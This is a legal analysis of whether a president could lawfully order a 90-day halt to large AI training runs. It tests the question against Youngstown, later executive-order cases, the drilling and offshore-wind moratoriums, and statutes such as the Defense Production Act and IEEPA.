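Black's opinion is formally the opinion of the Court because four justices joined it. Bellia argues that the separate opinions nonetheless weakened it considerably. Only Douglas clearly agreed that the seizure was unlawful because it was legislative. Frankfurter, Jackson, Burton and Clark decided the case on the ground that the seizure conflicted with what Congress had provided. She concludes that a president may still have some powers that the text of the Constitution only implies.

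Fisher counts the votes similarly in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, writing that only Black and Douglas insisted that a president needs specific authority from the Constitution or a statute to seize private property. Other writers read the ruling more broadly. *Youngstown Goes to War* presents it as a rejection of inherent, unilateral presidential power. A lawyer's newsletter, *Trump's December 11, 2025 AI Order*, applies a broad reading to an executive order on uniform AI regulation, although that order did not involve taking over any company.

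The difference matters for Order 1. If Congress has said nothing about halting AI training and the justices of 1952 apply their own reasoning to the order, neither side can be sure of five votes. Black and Douglas would vote against it. Jackson would probably join them because he thought little of inherent emergency powers, though his second category leaves him some room. Frankfurter and Burton had reserved the question. Clark would want to know how grave the danger was, and Vinson's group would want to know which of Congress's programs the pause protected.

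If Congress had set out a procedure for dangerous models and the president bypassed it, all six members of the original majority would have a reason to rule against him, even if he had left the developer in possession.

### The case for asking less of a pause

A president's lawyers would begin by pointing out that the Court upheld an injunction against "continuing the seizure and possession of the plants." Black's discussion of rules of conduct explained that result, but nobody had asked the Court to rule on an order that only forbade something. According to Bellia, an early critic compared the decision to a "restricted railroad ticket, good for this day and train only." A court that agreed could decline to extend the decision to Order 1.

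This is a fair argument about the judgment, but lower courts are supposed to follow the reasoning of a majority opinion as well as its result, and Black's reasoning did not depend on possession. To avoid that reasoning, the president has to rely on the concurring opinions, under which a court would turn directly to what Congress has done.

The lawyers would also stress that Order 1 ends after 90 days and destroys nothing. Frankfurter had left open whether a short seizure would be lawful, so a short restriction ought to be easier to defend. However, the seizure he described would end automatically unless Congress approved it, whereas Order 1 lasts the full 90 days whatever Congress does. Ninety days is also longer than the 80 that Congress allowed in the Taft-Hartley Act, whose sponsors thought 80 days would be enough time to consider emergency legislation. Truman's seizure was temporary too,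 and Vinson said so repeatedly without persuading the majority.

Reversibility is only partly true of a pause, since the developer gets its checkpoint back but perhaps not its lead over rivals.

The last part of the case is the most persuasive. In 1947 Congress considered granting the power that Truman later used, and refused. It has not similarly voted against letting a president pause AI training. If no other statute conflicts with Order 1, the order belongs in Jackson's second category, where a president has a real chance of winning, rather than the third, where he has almost none.

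Thomas Geoghegan made a more ambitious argument in *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, published in The New Republic in May 2023. He proposed that the President place independent directors on the boards of leading AI companies and declare an emergency, if only to determine when a pause should take effect. Geoghegan wrote that this would be an inherent emergency power unless Congress overrode the President. He argued that the steel case was different because making steel did not threaten the existence of the state, and because his plan would leave the AI companies in private ownership.

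Neither ownership nor danger convincingly separates an AI pause from the steel seizure. Truman also left the steel companies in private ownership. The government argued in 1952 that a steel shortage would cost soldiers their lives, and the majority did not dismiss the claim. Douglas accepted that the emergency was serious but answered that it "did not create power." A greater danger would help a president under Clark's test, and perhaps under Burton's, but it would not answer Black's or Douglas's objections. Geoghegan also suggests that in a true emergency a president could ignore an adverse ruling, as Lincoln once did, but this assumes the president has already lost the legal argument.

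### The case for asking the same of a pause

A developer's lawyers would answer that a ban on lawful work is the plainest example of a rule of conduct. The order, they would say, forbids training models above a certain size, which was legal the day before, and nothing has changed except the President's opinion. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) takes a similar view of licensing, arguing that presidents do not typically create comprehensive licensing programs for transformative technologies by "executive fiat," and in most cases should not. Order 1 is simpler than a licensing program, but for 90 days it is stricter, because a developer cannot apply for permission.

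The steel opinions contain two examples of the government halting an activity without taking possession of property. One is the Taft-Hartley injunction, which ordered people to stop doing something lawful, for a limited time, because their conduct endangered the country. Order 1 does nearly the same thing, but under the act the President could not do it alone. He needed a report from a board of inquiry and a court order, and Congress had set the injunction's maximum length.

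The other is the Bank Holiday of March 1933, when Roosevelt closed the nation's banks by proclamation. Owners kept their banks but could not do business. Jackson noted that the proclamation relied "expressly and solely" on an act of Congress from 1917 and claimed no constitutional power. Vinson cited the same event as an example of presidential initiative, which is compatible with Jackson's description because a president can take the initiative under a statute. Both examples show that the government treated a statute as the normal way to stop lawful activity without taking property, but they don't prove that a president must have one to stop private work.

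The developer would add that Jackson's categories depend on the will of Congress, regardless of how severe the order is. If Congress has forbidden something, a president cannot claim a lower standard by doing a mild version of it. This is right, but it also works against the developer, because it means that the $450 million bill and the lost lead do not move Order 1 toward the third category.

The harm still helps answer the claim that a pause is the lesser intrusion, since a pause can cost a company more than a seizure does. If a seizure required a statute and a pause did not, presidents would have a reason to choose a pause, which leaves the owner nominally in control, even when it did more damage.

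The developer has the better argument on whether a president needs some source of law for Order 1. No justice in the majority suggested that a president may command private companies freely as long as he leaves them in possession. The president's side has a point about how closely a court should scrutinize the order, because without a seizure, most of the evidence that put Truman in the third category is missing. The president would then be in the second category, where he must still find a constitutional power to stop lawful computing inside the United States. The concurring opinions help him most if the danger is specific and imminent, the order covers only the training runs that cause it, and the order lapses within weeks unless Congress votes to continue it.

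## Checking the answer against later presidential orders that took no property

The justices in the steel case ruled on a takeover, so the claim that a ban also needs a source of law extends their reasoning to a question they did not decide. Other rulings, two of them older than the steel case, test that extension because they concern presidents and cabinet secretaries who commanded or forbade something without taking over a business. Presidents have won several such cases, but each time with help from Congress. If they had usually won without pointing to any law, Order 1 would be much safer than the steel opinions suggest.

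### Land the government already owned

The order most like Order 1 in form dates from 1909. Federal law then let anyone explore public land for oil and acquire the land for a nominal sum. Because a well on one lot could drain the oil under the next, operators in California were pumping as fast as they could. The director of the Geological Survey warned that the government would soon own no oil land there and would have to buy back oil it had practically given away, some of it for the Navy. On September 27, President William Howard Taft temporarily closed the public land within about three million acres of California and Wyoming to new claims. He acted "in aid of proposed legislation," and a president might describe a pause on AI training the same way.

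Prospectors ignored the order, drilled on a closed tract in Wyoming and struck oil. The Midwest Oil Company and others took over the claim, and the government sued them for the land and 50,000 barrels of oil. The company argued that Congress had declared the land open, and that a president cannot suspend a statute because he prefers a different one. Its lawyers pointed out that Taft himself had told Congress his power to withdraw land was not clear.

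In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Midwest Oil Company* (1915), the government claimed three sources of power: the President's role as Commander in Chief, his general executive power, and the tacit consent of Congress. The majority relied on long practice and Congress's consent to it, and left open whether Taft could have acted if no president had done so before. No statute authorized any of the 252 earlier orders that Frankfurter later cited, of which 99 concerned Indian reservations, 109 military reservations and 44 bird reserves. Congress knew about the practice. In 1902 the Senate asked the Interior Department which lands it had withdrawn and on what authority. The department listed about a hundred withdrawals and claimed a long-recognized power to make them, and Congress did not object. The Court took this silence for consent, though it added that a president cannot create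 a power simply by using it.

The Court compared the President to an agent who manages land for its owner. An owner who watches the agent hold back land from sale for decades without complaining has presumably agreed to it. The Court also thought the practice harmed no private person, because nobody has a right to public land before starting a valid claim. Taft had let existing valid claims go ahead, whereas Order 1 stops training runs that developers have already begun.

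Lawyers still argue from long presidential practice, which Frankfurter called "the gloss which life has written upon" the Constitution's words. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown ‘Gloss’ Idea* (2026), the law professor Franklin Rosenblatt expected the administration to use this argument to defend the invasion of Venezuela. Presidents could hardly establish a long practice of issuing pause orders, because a developer would probably sue over the first one.

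### Conditions attached to federal contracts

In 1978 President Jimmy Carter wanted to slow inflation, but no statute then let him control wages and prices. In Executive Order 12092, he instead told a federal council to set voluntary standards. Companies seeking government contracts worth more than $5 million had to certify that they followed the standards, which put companies that depended on federal work under strong pressure to comply.

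Congress's auditing agency, GAO, concluded in *Administration's Anti-Inflation Program as Applied to Government Procurement* (1979) that the President could not impose mandatory controls on the economy without legislation, but it treated conditions on government contracts as a separate question. The Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Director, Council on Wage and Price Stability* (1978) found authority for those conditions in the Procurement Act, a 1949 statute on federal purchasing.

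Labor unions sued and won before a trial judge in *American Fed. of Labor v. Kahn* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1979). Nine days after hearing the case, the full U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reversed him in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). The Procurement Act lets the President set policies for economical and efficient purchasing, and the appeals court thought wage and price restraint was likely enough to save the government money. It also reasoned that nobody has a right to a government contract.

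A dissent in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* applied Black's steel seizure opinion to Carter's order almost point by point and concluded that Carter, like Truman, had in effect made a law. That was a fair description of the order, but the argument failed because the majority found that a statute authorized it, and a president acting under a statute may issue an order that looks like a law.

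President Bill Clinton relied on the same statute in 1995, when he barred large federal contractors from hiring permanent replacements for workers on a lawful strike. The Justice Department defended the order by arguing that every court to consider the question had read the President's purchasing power broadly. The D.C. Circuit had upheld Carter's conditions, but it struck down Clinton's order in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). Federal labor law left employers free to hire permanent replacements, and the court held that the President could not use purchasing power to take that freedom away. The court also noted that the order set labor policy for thousands of companies and millions of workers, which is more like regulating an industry than buying supplies.

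In September 2021 President Joe Biden used the Procurement Act to require COVID-19 vaccination for people working on federal contracts. The Eleventh Circuit and the Fifth Circuit ruled against the mandate in 2022, and the Sixth Circuit did so in January 2023. These courts thought a statute about buying goods and services efficiently did not give the President power over the health of contractors' employees. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate that April. Biden revoked it in May, and in December the Ninth Circuit vacated its decision because nothing was left to decide. That decision is therefore no longer precedent, and the Supreme Court never settled the disagreement among the circuits.

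A president could try to impose a pause through purchasing, by having agencies buy AI services only from developers that keep their training runs below a threshold. The government would have to explain how this condition makes its purchasing cheaper or better, which is harder than it was for wage restraint. A developer could also refuse the condition and lose the federal business, a choice that Order 1 does not give it.

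### Foreign claims and foreign conflicts

The best precedent for a president who acts without a clear statute is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, claimed more than $3 million from Iran's atomic energy agency for work on a planned nuclear plant. It had obtained attachments, court orders that tied up Iranian assets to secure the debt. In January 1981 the United States agreed to end such lawsuits in the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran. Carter and his successor, Ronald Reagan, issued orders that cancelled the attachments, sent Iran's assets out of the country and suspended the claims, which an international tribunal would hear instead. The presidents thus stopped a private company from pursuing a debt in an American court without taking over any business.

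The Supreme Court upheld the orders eight days after argument. It upheld the President's action on the attachments under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute at issue in the 2026 tariff ruling. No statute authorized him to suspend the claims, but the Court found that Congress had accepted the practice of presidents settling Americans' claims against foreign governments. Presidents had long done so, at least ten times since 1952, and Congress had set up a commission to distribute the proceeds. Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote the opinion and had been Jackson's law clerk when the Court decided the steel case, stressed that the decision was narrow and did not give the President a general power to settle claims.

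The Supreme Court considered the limits of that reasoning in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens because the police had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. In 2005 President George W. Bush announced in a memorandum that state courts would carry out the ruling. Texas refused in the case of José Medellín, who was on death row, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three. The Court held that the treaties behind the ruling did not bind state courts unless Congress passed a law to that effect, and that the President could not make that law himself. The government cited the practice of settling foreign claims, but the Court replied that it knew of no earlier presidential directive telling state courts to reopen criminal cases.

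If a president agreed with China to pause large training runs and then, without a law from Congress, ordered American developers to comply, the two decisions suggest that the order would be much closer to Bush's memorandum than to the Iranian settlement. The government would cite the settlement, but there the President gave up Americans' claims against a foreign state, as many presidents had done. The pause order would restrict what Americans do with their own computers at home.

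Even a real foreign conflict does not let a president go beyond the limits Congress has set. In *Little v. Barreme*, the 1804 case that persuaded Clark in the steel dispute, the Secretary of the Navy had issued instructions for President John Adams that covered more ships than the statute did. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had at first been inclined to excuse Captain George Little for following those instructions, but the Court held Little personally liable to the owners of the ship he had captured. Modern officials have immunities that make personal liability unlikely, but an instruction from the President still does not make an unauthorized act lawful.

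### The drilling moratorium of 2010

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people and starting an oil spill that lasted for months. President Barack Obama asked Interior Secretary Ken Salazar for a safety report within thirty days. On May 28 Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months but did not take over any rigs. His moratorium stopped lawful work across the industry because one company's accident had shown how badly that work could go wrong.

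Salazar was in a far stronger position than Truman because he had a statute and because the drilling took place on seabed that the government controls and leases out. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act requires the Interior Department to write regulations for suspending work under a federal lease or permit when the work threatens serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment.

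He still lost in court. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply vessels for the rigs, sued on June 7. Judge Martin Feldman held a hearing on June 21 and blocked the moratorium the next day. Feldman applied the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies must act. It lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious." An agency has to look at the relevant evidence and explain how that evidence led to its decision, and the judge may not simply substitute his own view for the agency's.

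The explanation for the drilling moratorium was poor. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that Salazar's report omitted how long the recommended safety measures would take and what irreparable harm called for a halt. Outside experts had reviewed a draft that proposed pausing exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, but the final notice covered wells deeper than 500 feet. According to the report's summary, seven experts had reviewed its recommendations, but five of them, along with three other experts, said publicly that they did not agree with a blanket moratorium. Jenner & Block's *Court Grants Preliminary Injunction Blocking Deepwater Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2010) reports that Feldman called the halt "blanket, generic" and even "punitive."

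On July 8 an appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's injunction. Four days later Salazar withdrew the moratorium and issued a new one with a better justification, which ran 22 pages. The new moratorium defined the banned drilling by type of safety equipment instead of by depth, but it covered the same rigs and had the same end date, November 30. The government then asked Feldman to dismiss the lawsuit because the order it attacked no longer existed. He refused on September 1. In a second ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana worried that agencies could use such replacements to manipulate the courts' jurisdiction.

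The new moratorium nevertheless stayed in force until Salazar lifted it in October. Feldman later held the Interior Department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had covered only the first order. The companies' victory gave them twenty days between the two moratoriums. A president who lost in court over Order 1 could also issue a rewritten version, and since the order lasts only 90 days, the new one might expire before a court ruled on it.

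### The stop-work orders against offshore wind

The closest match to Order 1 came in 2025. President Donald Trump suspended new federal permits for wind energy on his first day back in office that January. In August, the Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) ordered the developer of Revolution Wind to stop building its wind farm off Rhode Island. The project was about 80 percent complete. BOEM cited national security, and its claim centered on electromagnetic emissions from the transmission cable, according to E&E News' *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind*.

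According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Revolution Wind, LLC v. Burgum*, the developer had invested about $5 billion and said it was losing $2 million a day. It sued on September 4, and on September 22 Judge Royce Lamberth let construction resume. WBUR (2025) quoted him calling the halt the "height of arbitrary and capricious action." Lawlor's *D.C. Federal Judge Allows Revolution Wind Developers to Resume Work* reported that he also found BOEM had pointed to no factual findings to support the halt. The government did not appeal.

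On December 22, 2025, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management stopped work on five wind farms, including Revolution Wind. Its *Director's Order* (2025) to one developer suspended all activity for 90 days "for reasons of national security," cited a new classified assessment by the Defense Department, and allowed for extensions. The developers kept their leases, turbines and staff, and could still do anything needed for safety. A president could use the same text for Order 1 with only a few words changed.

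All five developers sued, and by February 2 four judges in three courts had blocked all five orders. According to the National Wildlife Federation, the judge in the Virginia case first refused an immediate restraining order, then granted an injunction about two weeks later. Sunrise Wind, off New York, waited longest, at six weeks. JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026) puts its losses at $2.5 million a day, or about $105 million over that time. The developer in Order 1 would have spent $210 million on idle computing in the same period.

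The government asked the judges for nearly absolute deference on national security and offered to show them the classified evidence in private, according to *Five for Five* (2026), the law firm Troutman's comparison of the rulings. Lamberth read the classified report and ruled against the government anyway. He noted that the Interior Department had waited a month before acting on it (Storrow, 2026, *Revolution Wind beats Trump in court, raising hope for other frozen projects*). He also noted that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had criticized wind power in interviews for its costs and its effects on wildlife, which are unrelated to security. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, he found that the "purportedly new classified information does not constitute a sufficient explanation" for stopping all work.

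Other judges looked at whether the halt fit the danger. The government said that turning turbines could interfere with military radar, yet its orders stopped construction and let finished turbines keep turning. Judge Brian Murphy called this "irrational" in the case of Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, where 44 of 62 turbines were already producing electricity. Some judges also objected that BOEM had sent nearly identical orders to five projects and had shown little interest in measures short of a halt. The judges did not have to decide how dangerous the turbines were, because they took the government's stated concern as given and asked whether the order made sense in light of it.

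All five rulings went the same way, but they are narrow. Each was preliminary and rested only on the APA. The judges declined to decide whether the statute lets BOEM suspend a project for national security, or whether the orders violated the Fifth Amendment. As Troutman points out, nobody knows how they would have ruled if they had been given a detailed analysis of each site.

A developer facing Order 1 would use several of these arguments. If the government said that today's models help hackers, the developer would ask why it may keep selling them but must stop training new ones. If the government instead feared what the next model could do, the halt would fit the danger much better, but officials would still have to explain why they chose a particular compute threshold, as Salazar had to explain his 500 feet. The APA applies to agencies but not to the President, so the developer would probably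 bring this challenge against whichever department enforced the order.

### After the wind injunctions

The government also used other means to slow the wind industry. By July 2026 it had spent $2.7 billion on agreements that ended nine planned wind farms, according to *Trump administration spending nearly $3 billion to kill offshore wind projects* (Patteson, 2026). In August a court allowed BOEM to reconsider construction permits it had issued to the Atlantic Shores project under Biden, according to *Trump admin to reconsider permits for Atlantic Shores wind project* (Zhang, 2026).

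The administration also lost or gave up some court cases. In June the Interior Department dropped its appeal of a ruling against the pause on new wind approvals (Farah and Clark, 2026, *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*). On August 6 a judge in Oregon ordered the Defense Department to finish its stalled reviews of wind projects on land (Tamborrino, 2026, *Judge orders Pentagon to restart stalled wind project reviews*). The industry had complained that the department was blocking projects by not finishing the reviews.

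Most of these methods work only if the developer needs something from the government, such as a permit, a lease or a security review. An AI developer needs no federal permit to start a training run, so the President has nothing to reconsider or delay. He could offer to pay for a pause, but he would need money from Congress and the developer's agreement.

### How far a private training run is from these cases

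| Order | What it governed | What Congress had done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy instructions, 1799 | Ships leaving French ports | Authorized the capture only of ships going there | Unlawful |
| Taft's withdrawal, 1909 | New claims to public land | Opened the land, but tolerated decades of withdrawals | Upheld |
| Carter's wage and price standards, 1978 | Companies seeking federal contracts | Gave the President power over purchasing | Upheld |
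| Carter's and Reagan's Iran orders, 1981 | Claims against a foreign state | Authorized part, and had long accepted similar settlements | Upheld |
| Clinton's ban on replacing strikers, 1995 | Federal contractors' hiring | Left employers free to hire replacements | Struck down |
| Bush's memorandum, 2005 | State criminal cases | Had not made the treaty duty binding on state courts | No legal force |
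| Biden's vaccine mandate, 2021 | People working on federal contracts | Gave the President power over purchasing | Blocked in three appeals courts; later revoked |
| Salazar's first moratorium, 2010 | Drilling on leased federal seabed | Authorized suspensions for serious threats | Blocked, then replaced |
| Wind stop-work orders, 2025 | Building on leased federal seabed | Authorized some suspensions; courts did not decide which | All blocked |

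The presidents who won were managing the government's own land, its purchasing or its disputes with foreign states. In each of these fields the government acts partly as an owner, a customer or a negotiator, and Congress had either passed a statute or long tolerated the practice. But presidents also lost in these fields. Clinton and Biden were setting terms for contractors, Bush was carrying out a treaty obligation, and the drilling and wind orders applied to federally controlled seabed.

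Order 1 is outside all three fields because the chips and data centers are private, the run needs no federal contract, and the developer is an American company working in the United States. Some runs could come closer. For example, if the developer trained in a data center on leased federal land, the lease might let the government suspend work there. That would help the President only with that site, while Order 1 covers every developer in the country.

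These cases may be a poor sample, because companies often obey a president or strike a deal instead of suing. When BOEM first stopped Equinor's Empire Wind project in 2025, Equinor negotiated, and the administration lifted the order after claiming a deal with New York's governor over gas pipelines. Presidents may therefore get their way more often than the case reports suggest. But Equinor did not concede that the order was lawful, and it sued over the next one.

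The losses also differ in how the government could respond. Salazar could replace his moratorium within three weeks because he had the power to suspend drilling and lacked only a good explanation. If a president issued Order 1 without any statute behind it, explaining it more fully would not fix it, because the president would still lack the power to issue it.

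## Looking for a statute that authorizes a halt to training

If a statute authorizes Order 1, a court will put the order in Jackson's first category, where presidents nearly always win. The statute's words have to cover what the order does. Lawyers check this by comparing what the order commands with the verbs the statute uses to describe what the President may do. They then look at what those verbs apply to, what the President must find before acting, and when the power expires.

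Order 1 requires companies to stop large computations inside the United States for 90 days, on chips they own or rent. A statute authorizing this would need a verb such as "stop," "suspend" or "prohibit" that applies to an American company's use of its own equipment. Salazar had comparable authority in 2010 because the law on offshore drilling provided for suspending work. No federal statute mentions suspending a training run, so a president would have to adapt a law Congress wrote for something else. The likeliest candidates are the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Export Control Reform Act.

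### Whether "allocate" can mean "leave idle"

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to steer industry toward military needs during the Korean War. Its main provision lets the President make a company accept defense contracts and perform them before its other work. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense, according to the text published by govinfo.

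Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, compares the priority power to jumping a queue, and notes that agencies use it regularly. The power doesn't fit Order 1, which doesn't require the developer to supply anything. A president might still get a similar result by buying computing. If the developer rents its chips from a cloud company, the government could place a priority order with that company for the same chips, which would stop the training run. At the developer's price, 90 days would cost the government $450 million. Congress would have to provide the money, and officials would need a genuine defense use for the chips.

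The allocation power is broader and much less tested. The government used it during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production, and two administrations used it during the pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the power since Korea.

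A president's lawyers would argue that computing is a service, that a data center is a facility, and that a power to allocate them "to such extent" as the President sees fit includes allocating none. The Commerce Department's regulation, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, supports their argument because it provides for allocation orders that require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or that forbid the use of particular facilities. The government also closed gold mines in 1942 under a similarly worded wartime allocation power.

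An allocation also has to promote "national defense." After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress widened the statutory definition of that term to cover the protection of critical infrastructure. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) gives the full definition. If officials had evidence that the next model could break into power grids, they could plausibly argue that halting its training protected critical infrastructure.

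The developer would answer that to allocate something is to divide it among uses. When the government rationed copper, it took the metal from one buyer so that another could have it. Order 1 frees up a great deal of computing without assigning it to another use. The Commerce regulation also reserves allocation for shortages in which priority orders can't meet defense needs or would badly disrupt the economy. A president who pauses training is worried about what the chips will produce, not about a shortage of chips. Mehra reads the whole act as a law for securing the supplies the country's defense requires.

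Another limit supports the same conclusion. The President may not use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian buyers. Order 1 may escape this limit because it controls what a developer makes rather than how anyone distributes a material, but the required findings again concern scarcity.

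The developer has the better reading, although the regulation supports the president's reading more than the statute alone does. The president could strengthen his case by rewriting the order to reserve 60 percent of the developer's chips for a military program that needed them. That would be an allocation in the ordinary sense, and the training run would probably stop. But it would also give the government the use of the chips, so the version of Order 1 that best fits the Defense Production Act also looks most like a seizure.

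If the act did apply, it would provide a penalty, which an order without a statute lacks. Willful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is only about three minutes of the developer's computing bill, but executives would take the prison term seriously.

### Whether the act is still in force

The allocation power is temporary. In December 2025, Congress extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A few other sections, including the one on reviewing foreign investments, never expire.

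It is unclear whether Congress extended the power beyond that date. In June 2026, Representative Gary Palmer of Alabama proposed extending it to 2031 in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The administration was still steering money under the act to energy projects in October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). That suggests the act survived but doesn't prove it, because the government can still carry out existing commitments after a lapse. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's analysis of the 2025 lapse, this was true of existing contracts, but agencies could not issue new ones with priority ratings until Congress acted. A new allocation order would presumably have to wait as well.

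Congress has let the act lapse before, including during the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush then issued an executive order that imitated some of its provisions, as Mehra describes. The order relied on other statutes, including the military draft law that Clark had cited in the steel case.

The original act let the President requisition property, under the procedure that Truman's lawyers had found too slow. Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, along with the powers to control wages and prices and to settle labor disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president could therefore no longer use the act to take possession of an AI company. A developer facing Order 1 could also argue that courts should not read the surviving powers so broadly that they replace the ones Congress dropped.

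### The reporting order and the threat against Anthropic

President Biden applied the Defense Production Act to AI in October 2023. His order required companies to report on training runs above 10^26 operations, including how they protected the model weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The authority he relied on also lets the President inspect records and premises. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

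Mehra argues that even this went too far, because the President may demand information only for the purposes of the act, and the order dealt largely with speculative harms unconnected to defense supplies. The statute leaves much of that judgment to the President, so her argument might have failed in court. For Order 1, a president could use this power only to get information, which would help him choose a threshold and find out which developers were close to it.

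On February 24, 2026, the government threatened to go much further. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and warned that he would invoke the act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein assumes that Hegseth meant the powers to compel contracts and allocate services, and finds that how far those powers extend depends on what the government demanded.

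If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract, it could claim to be buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product. The statute's text doesn't clearly settle this, though Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government. A demand to retrain Claude without its safety training would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some agencies believe they can make a company supply things it doesn't ordinarily sell, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. By default, the Commerce regulation lets companies turn down priority orders for items they don't supply.

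Order 1 fits the act's text even less well, because it gives the government nothing to use, while both demands that Rozenshtein considers would have given the Pentagon a working model. The dispute therefore gives a president little support for a pause, though it does confirm that government lawyers think the act covers AI companies.

It does suggest how a president might get a pause without a good legal argument. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. A developer threatened with criminal penalties within days might postpone a training run even if its lawyers expected to win eventually.

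### Emergency powers over foreign property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 contains wording that the Defense Production Act lacks. It allows the President, after declaring a national emergency, to "prevent or prohibit" the use of property. Read alone, those words would cover Order 1 almost perfectly.

Order 1 would be hard to fit within IEEPA's conditions. The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad, and the property must be something in which a foreign country or a foreign national "has any interest." National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026) describes the act as granting power over certain foreign-related transactions. But in Order 1, an American company uses its own or rented chips, in American buildings, to train a model for itself.

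A president could probably meet the condition about the source of the threat by citing foreign attempts to steal model weights. The property condition is harder to meet. Several leading developers have foreign investors, and courts have read "any interest" broadly in sanctions cases, but a shareholder does not ordinarily own the company's computers. Even if a court accepted the argument, the order would bind only developers with foreign money or partners, and the others could train models just as large.

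The emergency powers act does fit training that foreigners do on American computers. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act for American developers, but it used the emergency powers act for foreigners who rented American cloud computers to train large models. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report those customers. A president could probably use the same act to stop a training run in Virginia that a Chinese company had paid for.

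The developer could also argue from the act's history. Roosevelt declared his Bank Holiday under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress immediately amended to confirm that he could control banking in a peacetime emergency. In 1977 Congress limited the old act to wartime and wrote the new one for other emergencies. The House committee responsible explained that the new act left out the power to regulate purely domestic transactions. A court could treat this omission much as Frankfurter treated the 1947 vote, but the evidence is weaker here because the domestic power that Congress withheld mostly concerned money and credit.

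### Tariffs, evictions and the demand for clear words

A recent tariff case shows how the Supreme Court reads emergency statutes. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade imbalances and imposed tariffs under the emergency powers act, which lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled six to three that those words do not authorize tariffs. The tariffs had stayed in effect until then because the lower courts paused their own rulings (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

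In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax. The act never mentions tariffs, and no earlier president had used it to impose them. The ruling does little to directly weaken the legal case for Order 1, which imposes no tax.

The Court's reasoning is more of a problem. The government had argued that a president who may ban an import may also take the milder step of taxing it. The majority answered that imposing tariffs is a different kind of power, which Congress has to grant separately. A president relying on the Defense Production Act might argue similarly that if he may assign an entire data center to the military, he may take the milder step of leaving part of it idle. After the tariff ruling, he would have to show that the power to "allocate" itself includes the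 power to leave a facility idle.

Roberts also relied on the *major questions doctrine*. Under this rule, when the executive branch claims a power of vast economic and political significance, a court looks for clear authorization from Congress and does not accept vague or marginal wording as sufficient. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of the opinion. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

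A 2021 ruling on evictions, *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, is closer to Order 1. During the COVID-19 pandemic the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords in most of the country from evicting tenants who could not pay, on the theory that evicted people would move in with others and spread the disease. The landlords kept their buildings, but the ban temporarily forbade evictions that had previously been lawful.

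The CDC relied on a 1944 law that lets it make the regulations it judges necessary to prevent the spread of disease between states. The agency had a good case on those words alone. But the next sentence of the law gives examples such as inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of contaminated articles. Six justices concluded that these examples limited the general power to measures that deal directly with the disease. They added that even if the text were ambiguous, the scope of the claimed power would count against the agency. The eviction ban covered at least 80 percent of the country, and Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in rental assistance, which indicated how much money was at stake.

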